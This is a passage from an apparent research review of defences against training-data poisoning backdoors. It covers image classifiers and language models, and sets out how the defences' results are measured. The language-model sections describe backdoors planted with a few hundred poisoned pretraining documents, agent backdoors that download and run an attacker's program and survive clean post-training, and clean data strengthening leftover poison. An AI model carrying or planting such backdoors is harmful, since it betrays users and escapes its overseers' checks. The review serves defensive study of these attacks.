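| CBD | Epochs for the first network | Accuracy on held-out training data, which does not reveal a backdoor |
| HARVEY | Learning threshold and weight on unlearning, both 0.01 | The split or accuracy suffered at 0.02 and 0.015 respectively |
| Victim and Beneficiary | Entropy cut-off | Trials with BadNets and Blend, though an automatic version worked nearly as well |
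| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Number of poisoned images | Qi and colleagues supplied the true number |
| CGD | Two fractions and a stopping point | A comparison of fractions by ASR over 11 attacks, and a minimum clean accuracy |
| Coreset selection, A-ABL | Cut-off for keeping images | The method calculates it from the suspect data |

Huang and colleagues used one setting of DBD for every attack, which is more realistic than tuning it for each. But a setting that works against six known attacks may fail against another, and the trainer wouldn't notice. Calculating a cut-off from the data avoids having to guess the setting, though it still relies on the defence's assumption about how poisoned examples behave.

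### What a few verified examples buy

A hundred clean images can protect against a wider range of attacks than none. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, PGRL, which uses 100 clean images, was the only method that stopped all three attacks at both poisoning rates. DBD, which uses no clean images, stopped the two attacks with false labels but failed against Freq. The result also depends on how a method uses the clean images, since ASD had the same 100 and failed in four of the six cases.

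Verified examples can also reduce the guesswork in choosing settings. SCR uses its clean images to set a cut-off, so the trainer does not have to estimate the poisoning rate. In SCR's tests on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught 86% of the poison without any clean images, but it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. SCR caught nearly all of the poison with 300 clean images and without either of these facts.

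The difficulty of assembling a clean reference set depends on the attack. If the attack uses false labels, ordinary annotators can assemble a nearly clean set, and DBD already works fairly well without one. Verified examples help most against clean-label attacks, but they are harder to obtain there because annotators miss most of the poison and an expert must examine each image.

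## How is robustness measured, and how reliable are the figures?

Researchers measure robustness by planting a backdoor and comparing the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy with and without the defence. The figures usually hold for the setup in the paper, but they can change greatly with the poisoning rate, the dataset or the defence's settings. For example, the WaNet attack's ASR against the ABL defence on CIFAR-10 is 2% in one paper and 89% in another.

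### The usual test

A typical experiment uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. The researchers poison 5% or 10% of the training images, train one network normally and another with the defence, and test both networks on clean and triggered images. They repeat this with other attacks, and with older defences for comparison. Abad and colleagues found that most papers use three datasets, one to three types of network, up to five attacks, and five or six other defences for comparison. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the five defences most often used for comparison.

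Many papers omit either attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy, the two main measures. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers report ASR but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are about 80% and 39%. Some of these papers propose detectors, which need other measures. For a trained model, though, ASR means little without clean accuracy. If the target class is airplane, a model that never predicts "airplane" has an ASR of zero even though it misclassifies every airplane.

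Papers also disagree about what counts as a successful defense. Pu and colleagues require an ASR below 20%, while Jin and colleagues counted cases below 1%. Zhao and Wressnegger mark a result as a failure only if the ASR is above 90%, so an ASR of 56% fails by Pu and colleagues' rule but isn't marked as a failure in Zhao and Wressnegger's table. An ASR of 20% is still dangerous if the attacker can try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

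A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. If a defence lowers the ASR to 2% but robust accuracy is 60%, the model assigns the other 38% of triggered images to classes that are neither the true class nor the attacker's target. In the paper's tests, the share of such errors was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

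### Baselines and averages

The ASR after a defence is hard to interpret without the ASR before it. In Abad and colleagues' tests, Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on undefended ImageNet models, so any defence would have appeared to stop it. WaNet succeeded only 51% of the time on Pu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model, but almost every time on Zhao and Wressnegger's.

A low average ASR can hide an attack that almost always succeeds. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, ABL had an average ASR of 16.95%, which would pass the 20% rule. Five of the six attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but Blend succeeded 99.99% of the time, so an attacker who knew this would choose Blend.

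The averages may contain mistakes. Zhao and Wressnegger's table for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 shows six attacks, but the averages and worst cases below them are consistent with seven. For D-ST, the lowest accuracy in the six rows is 89.93%, yet the table gives a worst case of 86.51%. The discrepancy has little effect on HARVEY's average attack success rate.

The number of test images also limits precision. Most of Pu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with a defence are multiples of 1/910, which suggests they tested on about 910 images rather than the full 10,000. If none of 910 triggered images is classified as the target class, the true ASR could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to show that MeCa works well in these tests, but not to rank it above another defence with an ASR of 0.2%.

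### When a recall of 98.59% is not enough

High recall can make a filter look much safer than it is. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, D-ST caught 98.59% of the 5,000 images poisoned by the Blend attack, but the attack still succeeded 55.48% of the time.

If there are P poisoned images and C clean ones, a filter with recall R and false positive rate F leaves

(1 − R) · P poisoned images

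and their share of the remaining data is

(1 − R) · P / [(1 − R) · P + (1 − F) · C]

With P = 5,000 and R = 0.9859, about 70 poisoned images remained. D-ST also excluded roughly 64% of the 45,000 clean images from its clean set, which left about 16,200 images. The poisoned images made up 0.44% of these, compared with 0.16% if D-ST had kept every clean image. A high false positive rate therefore lowers accuracy and also increases the proportion of poisoned images in the clean set.

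The table compares this case with others from the same set of tests. Recall, share and ASR are percentages, and the counts are calculated from the recall.

| Defence and attack | Recall | Poisoned images left | Share of data kept as clean | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ST, BadNets | 99.98 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| D-ST, Blend | 98.59 | 70 | 0.44 | 55.48 |
| HARVEY, WaNet | 98.54 | 73 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
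| D-ST, input-aware | 89.24 | 538 | 1.34 | 22.00 |
| DBD, WaNet | 85.84 | 708 | 2.83 | 15.27 |

HARVEY missed slightly more poisoned images with WaNet than D-ST did with Blend, but the WaNet attack failed. The trigger probably explains part of the difference, because WaNet's slight warp is harder to learn than an overlay. The training method also matters, because HARVEY trains its final model only on the images it keeps, whereas D-ST learns its features from the whole dataset. The 4,930 Blend images that D-ST caught could therefore still have influenced its features. If so, the model needed the 70 missed images only to learn to connect those features with the target label.

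The number of poisoned images a filter misses does not predict the attack success rate (ASR) across attacks. D-ST missed almost eight times as many poisoned images from the input-aware attack as from Blend, but the input-aware attack succeeded less than half as often. The only way to find out whether a filter has removed enough poisoned images is to train a model on the remaining data and test it with the trigger.

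The recall a filter needs also depends on the number of poisoned images. To leave no more than ten out of 5,000, it needs 99.8% recall. If there are only 150, 93.4% is enough.

### ABL in two papers

Both Pu and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but their results differ widely.

| | Zhao and Wressnegger | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 5% |
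| ABL's loss threshold | Best of six values from 0 to 0.5 for each attack | 0.8 for every attack |
| BadNets trigger | 2-by-2 coloured square | 3-by-3 white square |
| Accuracy under BadNets, no defence | 93.80% | 92.00% |
| Accuracy under BadNets, ABL | 90.67% | 71.98% |
| ASR of BadNets, ABL | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| ASR of WaNet, no defence | 99.92% | 51.30% |
| ASR of WaNet, ABL | 55.81% | 88.57% |

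In Pu and colleagues' tests, the WaNet attack succeeded more often with ABL than without a defence. The test set had 910 images, so the margin of error on the 88.57% success rate is about two percentage points either way, and the size of the test set cannot explain the result.

Differences in poisoning rate might explain some differences between reported results. Wu and colleagues ran ABL against the label-consistent attack (CLB) on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned, and at 5% none were. For a clean-label attack, a 10% rate means that every training image of the target class carries the trigger, so the change is more extreme than for WaNet. Still, halving the rate can make ABL's filter fail completely, and its unlearning step then damages the real classes and leaves the backdoor in place.

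ABL's loss threshold is another likely cause. A threshold of 0.8 holds the network's confidence in the label of an ordinary clean image at about 45%, compared with 61% at the original 0.5. The network therefore learns less about real objects, which could lower accuracy and make it depend more on the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger also warn that a large threshold can reduce accuracy. But the threshold can't fully explain the 71.98%, because Pu and colleagues used the same one against the other four standard attacks and got accuracies between 82% and 87%.

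Zhao and Wressnegger chose the best threshold for each attack, which gave ABL an advantage that no real trainer would have. Pu and colleagues used one configuration throughout, which is more realistic, but 0.8 may have been a poor choice. Wu and colleagues found that changing a main setting of ABL made little difference against BadNets and Blend at a 5% poisoning rate, which adds to the uncertainty.

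Cropping and flipping the training images may also have affected the results. In some of Wu and colleagues' runs, the network learned BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, probably because cropping and flipping disrupted the small patch. ABL would then isolate the wrong images. Neither paper changed one setting at a time, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

DBD's results vary just as much. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.73% for Blend and 0.96% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger used the same dataset and type of network but measured 99.91% for Blend and 14.65% for BadNets. They poisoned twice as many images and, like Guo and colleagues, trained DBD's features for 1,000 epochs instead of 100.

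### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues' review, published in November 2025, shows that most testing is narrow. It covers 183 papers, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Elsewhere in the review, Abad and colleagues write "only on" these datasets, which is a much stronger claim. ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version, appears in about 20% of the papers. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean dataset.

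Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks on four types of network, using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used the default settings from each defence's published code. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates some methods, but a trainer without clean data would often have to use the defaults too.

They also assumed that the defender has clean images held back from training, to measure accuracy and to use as a reference for spotting anomalies. Several of the 15 defences, such as Neural Attention Distillation, repair a trained model with clean data, so their results are weak evidence of how a trainer without clean data would fare. The table covers six methods that work before or during training. PDB plants a second, harmless backdoor to counter the attacker's, and Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one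 part of the network and then replaces that part. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% | Accuracy, clean dataset | Accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 30.4 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 69.1 | 55.0 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 55.9 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 66.7 |
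| PDB | 34.3 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 71.6 | 62.2 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

Ordinary training on the clean dataset gave an average accuracy of about 80%, so every method in the table lost at least eight points even without an attack. None came close to the ASRs of about 1% that are common in papers on CIFAR-10. ABL lost no accuracy on the clean dataset, but its accuracy dropped to 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and to 18% at a rate of 20%.

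On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined a near-zero ASR with useful accuracy. Its ASR ranged from 0.1% to 1.4% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, and its accuracy stayed at about 71%. Surprisingly, the same method with the same default settings was only about 12% accurate on the easier CIFAR-100. Some networks may have already learned from clean data, which would explain the difference. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was 91% accurate on CIFAR-100, which is hard to achieve without pretraining on a larger dataset. If the ImageNet models also started from weights trained on clean ImageNet, those weights would be a form of clean reference data, and brief training on a small sifted set would preserve the models' accuracy and give a backdoor little chance to form.

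The other training-time methods did badly on ImageNet-1K. CBD's accuracy was between 30% and 33%, and its ASR was 59% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Spectral signatures left an ASR of at least 83% with an accuracy of about 15%. ABL's accuracy was at most 0.2% on every poisoned version of the dataset, little better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its average ASR was 0% at the two lowest poisoning rates, 33.3% at 5% and 100% at 20%. A model that predicts the same class for every image has an ASR of 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise, so the 33.3% probably means that one in three such models predicted the target class.

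A collapsed model can also distort other measures. To see which defences behave consistently, Abad and colleagues calculated how much each one's ASR varied between datasets. It varied least for Trap and Replace, PDB and the repair method I-BAU. On ImageNet-1K, however, accuracy was only 1% to 2% with I-BAU and 12% to 15% with Trap and Replace, and PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

Another problem is that a table with one run per attack cannot show random variation between training runs. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them.

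### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark makes comparisons fairer by running every defence on the same poisoned datasets with the same code. BackdoorBench, the most thorough one for image classifiers, includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its 2024 version reports results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poisoning rate, which ranges from 0.1% to 10%. Researchers can download the poisoned datasets and trained models to test a new defence. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) uses BackdoorBench's code to run the training-time defences in its comparison, on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

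BackdoorBench is less useful for a trainer without clean data, because most of its defences need some. Wu and colleagues list only six that use the poisoned dataset without a clean subset: spectral signatures, ABL, DBD, D-BR, D-ST and a pruning method called EP. Their implementation of SPECTRE uses clean images, although the original method does not need them.

The results show why defences need to be tested on more than BadNets and at more than one poisoning rate. Most defences stopped BadNets, but Blend, an equally old attack, still got past many of them on all four datasets. For spectral signatures, activation clustering, D-ST, D-BR and DBD, the ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate because the filters missed more images. For some repair methods, it rose at first and then fell sharply. Testing at only one rate can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is.

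Results also depend on which images are poisoned. Researchers usually pick them at random, and Wu and colleagues note that results then vary considerably between repeats of the same attack. In their tests, random selection worked better than two of the three deliberate strategies at a poisoning rate of 1%, while at 10% most strategies worked about equally well. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies language models, finds that choosing the examples better can make an attack much stronger, so tests with random selection may greatly understate the danger.

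*RPP* (2026) compares many detectors on ten attacks, including Narcissus. ABL caught 1.8% of the Narcissus poison and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean data, which is worse than flagging samples at random. Activation clustering was also worse than random, catching 9.3% of the poison and wrongly flagging 26.7% of the clean data. Spectral signatures did only slightly better than random, at 12.1% and 8.5%.

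Other results in *RPP* conflict with earlier ones. Activation clustering caught 92% of the poison from Adaptive-Patch and 88% from Adaptive-Blend, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it caught none from either attack with 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the number of poisoned images, since both attacks are much easier to detect when there are more. Results from two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same poisoning rate and proportion of cover samples, as well as the same attack.

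### A minimum test for a trainer without clean data

Abad and colleagues recommend varied datasets and attacks, repeated runs, running times and tests without an attack. A test for this setting also has to cover low poisoning rates and rule out hidden use of clean data. At a minimum, researchers should:

- Run the defence on an unpoisoned dataset and report the accuracy.
- Use several poisoning rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and go lower if the attack still works on an undefended model.
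- Include a clean-label attack and an attack with cover samples. Adaptive-Blend should have at least one cover sample for every poisoned image, as in its original form. For an optimised trigger such as Narcissus, also report the ASR on a model trained on clean data.
- Design at least one attack against the defence itself.
- Report the ASR without a defence, the number of poisoned images left after any filtering, and the ASR of the final model.
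- Give the worst result for each poisoning rate as well as the average.
- Repeat every experiment at least five times with different random seeds and different poisoned images. Even then, a defence that fails in a quarter of training runs has a 24% chance of passing all five.
- Report the running time next to that of ordinary training on the same hardware.
- Fix all settings in advance and use them for every attack. Researchers need clean test images and the trigger to calculate the final figures, but should not use either to choose a threshold or decide when to stop training.

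Testing six attacks at three poisoning rates, with five repeats of each combination and five runs on clean data, would take 95 runs for each dataset and network. At the speeds Zhao and Wressnegger measured on CIFAR-10, HARVEY would need just under four days on one graphics processor. DBD would need about 76 days, since each run took 19.25 hours with 1,000 epochs of self-supervised learning.

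## Do the methods work for language models?

Some of the methods work for language models, but researchers have tested them mainly in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model using a fairly small dataset. Several do well when the model classifies short texts, and one filter also does well on question answering. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from billions of words of web text, is harder to protect. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor at that stage.

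### What changes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns to predict the next token, and its loss on a text is the average cross-entropy over its tokens.

A backdoor attack on a language model may have no target class. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the attacker can specify a different response for every triggered input. Filters such as spectral signatures, which look for two groups inside each class, then have no classes to search.

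Long outputs also cause problems for rules that compare a prediction with a label, such as HARVEY's 50% threshold. If a language model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 95%, the complete answer has a probability of only 7.7%. Averaging the loss over the tokens avoids this problem, but an attacker can leave a correct answer intact and add one malicious sentence at the end, so that harmless tokens dominate the average.

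Pretraining usually passes over the data about once, whereas ABL and the coreset method of Zhao and Wressnegger rank images only after 20 epochs or more. In a single pass, the trainer gets one loss value per document, computed before the model has learned from that document. The loss can be unusually low only if similar documents came earlier, so the first poisoned documents would look like any other unfamiliar text. Deleting the suspects and training again would also roughly double the compute used for pretraining, which is already the most compute-intensive stage.

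Fine-tuning is closer to the image setting because it makes several passes over thousands of examples. But it starts from a pretrained model, so a trainer who fine-tunes someone else's model also has to trust that model.

### A near-constant number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely depends on the size of the training set. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models, though some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount for their size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or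 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

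Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, with a backdoor that made it comply when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result that adding clean data cannot weaken the effect of the poisoned examples.

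These numbers make filtering difficult. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. A recall of 60% would be enough to reduce 250 poisoned documents to 100, but an attacker who expected the filter could insert 10,000, and reducing those to 100 would require a recall of 99%. A certificate against 250 insertions would require a vote among at least 500 separately trained models.

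Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

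*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through the whole training process. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a single pass through 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then applied clean post-training in three stages: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This produced an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made it download and run a program from the attacker's server.

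The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts and had the agent attempt each prompt 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the attack succeeded after all three stages, for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary kind of file path | Trigger: a rare string |
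|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

With the other kind of poison, the figures for the largest model were only 3.2% and 0%.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's backdoor rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, so a test at that point would have missed the backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

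Counting the best of 32 attempts can give a success rate of 92.7% even if a single attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. An 8% rate would still be serious for an agent that runs commands all day.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the rare string, with one training run at each rate. The share of prompts fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rise is probably noise. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed for this kind of backdoor stays constant.

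At a rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. A filter with 99% recall would miss about 5,000 of them, twice as many as the corpus contained at the lowest rate tested. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, and that checking an agent's commands before they run is the more practical defence.

### Trapping the trigger in a shallow network

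The first defences against poisoned text were for classifiers. A common test is SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. The attacker adds a rare word or a fixed sentence to a review, or rewrites the review in a particular grammatical pattern or in biblical style, and gives it the target label.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, found a textual version of early learning. They froze the pretrained model RoBERTa and trained small classifiers on the output of different layers. The lowest layers contained enough information to recognise a trigger word or the biblical style, but not enough to judge a review. These triggers are a matter of wording, while judging a review depends on its meaning, which RoBERTa processes in higher layers.

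Their defence attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and trains it for one epoch before the main classifier starts. The honeypot's loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. A label to which the honeypot already gives 81% therefore has a factor of 0.9, and one at 4% has a factor of 0.2, so the honeypot concentrates on what it finds easy. The main classifier ignores an example whenever the honeypot's loss on it is less than a tenth of the main classifier's own recent average loss. CBD weights images in much the same way.

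The honeypot also withstood attacks designed against it. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when half of the triggered texts kept their correct labels, and 25% of the time when the attacker also lowered the poisoning rate and varied the trigger. Without the defence, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Cover samples (triggered samples with correct labels) defeated most loss-based image defences. But the honeypot's results depend heavily on the cut-off of 0.1. Lowering it to 0.05 raised the success rate of a word trigger from 7% to 35%, and raising it to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 94% to 84%.

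Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, also use a shallow network, made of the first few layers of the model, but train it jointly with the main one. Their method, denoised product of experts (DPoE), combines the main model's probabilities p with the shallow network's probabilities b:

combined prediction = softmax(ln p + β · ln b)

Softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and β sets how much weight the shallow network gets. Suppose there are two classes and β = 1. If the shallow network gives the target label 99% because it has detected the trigger, and the main model gives it 50%, the combined prediction is 99%. The loss is then only 0.01, so training does little to push the main model to learn the trigger. If the shallow network gives both classes 50%, the combined prediction equals the main model's, so training pushes the main model to learn the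 real task. The trainer keeps only the main model. The "denoised" part adds a standard technique for mislabelled data, such as training the model to give consistent predictions when random parts of it are switched off.

DPoE also includes a way to choose settings without clean data. After training, it treats texts on which the shallow network has high confidence and the main model has low confidence as poisoned, and texts with the opposite pattern as clean. The trainer picks the settings that give low accuracy on the first group and high accuracy on the second. This works only if the shallow network has learned the trigger, so it isn't an independent check on the defense.

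*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains early learning in terms of frequency, which is how rapidly a model's output varies as its input changes. A backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, so it is a low-frequency rule, and networks tend to learn those first. The paper's method, MuScleLoRA, freezes the model and trains small added modules. It multiplies the signals inside some of these modules by several scaling factors, which makes the higher-frequency real task easier to learn. It also steers each update towards the gradient from a few dozen clean examples, so the full method needs a clean reference set.

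The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the pretrained model BERT on SST-2. Poisoning rates ranged from 5% to 20%, and without a defence the attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time.

| Model | Word | Sentence | Grammar | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 11.2 | 21.9 | 25.2 | |
| Honeypot | 10.9 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 25.9 |
| DPoE | 6.1 | 12.6 | 23.0 | |
| MuScleLoRA | 12.9 | 19.0 | 25.1 | 33.2 |
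| MuScleLoRA without clean examples | 42.8 | 75.2 | 37.4 | 54.2 |

The row for clean data, from Liu and colleagues, is a baseline for the others. With two classes, every mistake goes to the other class, and rewriting a sentence causes some mistakes even without a backdoor, so a rate of 23% for the grammar trigger is about as low as a defence can be expected to reach. DPoE also worked on the larger Llama-2-7B, where attacks on SST-2 succeeded between 7% and 20% of the time. Without its clean examples, MuScleLoRA did much worse, and the sentence trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time on a set of news articles.

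### From labels to generated answers

Defenses that work on classifiers may not work on text generation. Liu and colleagues say that extending DPoE to generation would take substantial adaptation. MuScleLoRA needed none, but it often failed on question answering with Llama-2-7B in tests by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, 2024). On two datasets where the model answers from a supplied passage, five of six attacks still succeeded at least 71% of the time. On trivia questions, MuScleLoRA stopped the attacks, but accuracy fell from about 63% to 39%.

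GraCeFul filters the data before fine-tuning. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the model's output layer, which shows how that example would change the weights. It applies a cosine transform to the gradient, keeps the low-frequency part and reduces it to 32 numbers. It then divides the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. The method needs no clean examples, but it relies on a pretrained model and on poisoned examples being a minority.

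At a poisoning rate of 10%, GraCeFul found between 87% and 100% of the poisoned examples in four question-answering datasets. After filtering, every attack had a success rate of 0%, and accuracy stayed close to that of undefended models. Filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. An older filter, CUBE, trains the model on the poisoned data and then clusters the model's internal features. It removed every poisoned example and stopped every attack, but only 15% to 54% of the examples it removed were poisoned, and accuracy fell by up to nine points.

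The test was easier than it sounds because every poisoned answer ended with the same malicious sentence, and output-layer gradients depend directly on the words of the answer. GraCeFul may therefore have detected the repeated sentence rather than the trigger. Consistent with this, the attacks succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time when the filter used first-layer gradients instead. An attacker who varied the malicious answers might get past the filter. The reported attack success rate is also a lower bound, because it counts only answers that match the expected text exactly. The method always forms two clusters, so it would delete part of a clean dataset too.

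*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, much as PDB does for images. It adds a known phrase to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives them new labels. In a two-class task, label 0 becomes 2 and label 1 becomes 3. The trainer later adds the phrase to every input so that the model predicts a new label instead of the old one tied to the attacker's trigger. For generated text, a fixed prefix before the answer serves as the new label.

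On SST-2 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, P2P reduced the success rates of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%, with accuracy of about 96%. Zhao and colleagues also report that it works for mathematical problems and summaries. They describe the source of the altered examples inconsistently, both as text that the trainer generates or collects separately and as a subset of the untrusted data. If the examples come from the untrusted data, some of them contain the attacker's trigger and a false label, so the model may learn a new version of the backdoor along with the new labels.

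*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also uses defensive poisoning, in this case to try to neutralise triggers the trainer has never seen in instruction-following models. Other recent work falls outside this setting. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) assumes the defender has a private clean test set. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering triggers from a finished model without its training data. A trainer could use this kind of trigger recovery as a last check.

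### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean examples can strengthen leftover poison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then expanded the training data with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The model now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

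In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It connects German mainly with the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation, and the backdoor stays hidden. The clean lists show that the task goes with English too, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model:

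L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. There are n poisoned examples and m clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively.

With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give the backdoor a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. Filtering out 90% of the poison would then reduce it to 0.25, still about eight times the strength from all the poison alone. In this formula, removing poison always weakens the backdoor, so partial filtering helps, but adding clean examples of the same kind to dilute the remaining poison strengthens the backdoor. In the experiments,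 about 500 poisoned lists were enough alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The result also makes tests of data in isolation less reliable. A trainer who fine-tuned a model on one supplier's batch as a safety test could find nothing wrong, then introduce a backdoor by mixing that batch with others. Detectors that concentrate the poison, as HARVEY and MeCa do, might also have trouble. With 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A detector trained on suspect examples with a growing share of poison could therefore stop recognising the trigger, although Clarke and colleagues did not test such a detector.

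The effect also appears with harmful behavior and in image models. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed cheating on tasks under a prompt that asked for it. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When they made up 20% of an otherwise clean dataset, the model did so 15.7% of the time. The researchers also trained a small image network on 500 images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a patch and the label 7. It classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of digits from 0 to 4, it did so 60.5% of the time. In both cases, the network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, so the clean data extended the backdoor to new classes rather than creating it.

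The effect has limits. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and one model learned the backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists. When batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Pretraining batches usually average fewer than one, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

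### Which assumptions have evidence from text?

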